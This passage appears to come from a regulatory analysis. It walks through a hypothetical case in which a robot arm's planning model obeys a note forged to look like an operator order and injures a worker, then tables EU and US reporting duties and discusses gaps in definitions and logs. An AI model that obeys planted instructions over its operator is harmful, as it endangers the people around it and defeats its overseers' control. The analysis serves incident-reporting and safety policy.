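Suppose a robot arm in a factory uses a general-purpose model to plan its movements. In 2027, a visitor leaves a note beside the arm, written to look like an order from the operator. The arm follows it, swings into a space where someone is working and crushes the worker's hand. The worker needs surgery and a stay in hospital. The table shows who would have to report this in Europe and the United States. The table includes the model's developer only because the example assumes the model is powerful enough for the special rules to apply.

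| Who reports | To whom | As what | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer in the EU | National labour authority | Workplace accident | Depends on the country |
| Robot's maker in the EU | National product safety authority | Machine that presents a risk | Immediately |
| Robot's maker in the EU | National cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Vulnerability that an attacker has exploited | Early warning within 24 hours |
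| Model's developer, under the EU code | EU AI Office | Serious harm to health | 15 days |
| Employer in the US | Workplace safety regulator | Work injury | 24 hours under federal rules, 8 in California |
| Model's developer in California or New York | State emergency office or financial regulator's AI office | Critical safety incident, if this counts as loss of control | 15 days or 72 hours |

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires the report of an exploited vulnerability. The law covers products with digital parts, and its reporting duties began in September 2026. A model's tendency to follow instructions in notes seems to fit the law's broad definition of a vulnerability, but a maker could dispute this.

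The entry for California and New York is the least certain. The visitor never touched the weights, and one crushed hand is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The only remaining ground for reporting the injury is "loss of control", which neither law defines. The robot's owner briefly lost control of it, but the model was obeying the visitor, and legislators were probably thinking of models that escape human control altogether. A cautious developer would report the injury anyway. If the visitor had broken in and altered the weights, the same injury would clearly be a critical safety incident.

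The timing of the reports matters as much as the definitions. The employer must report the injury whatever caused it, so it can file that report on the first day. The maker needs good evidence that somebody attacked the robot before it reports an exploited vulnerability. If the visitor took the note away, the maker may never find that evidence, and the official records will then list the event as an ordinary machine accident.

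The robot's records may not help either. The Machinery Regulation requires evidence of interventions in the machine's hardware and software, and the visitor changed neither. The requirements due by August 2028 must reflect the AI Act's rules on logging and reporting serious incidents, which cover injuries whether or not anyone intended them. Whether the logs will include the picture of the note depends on details that the Commission still has to write.
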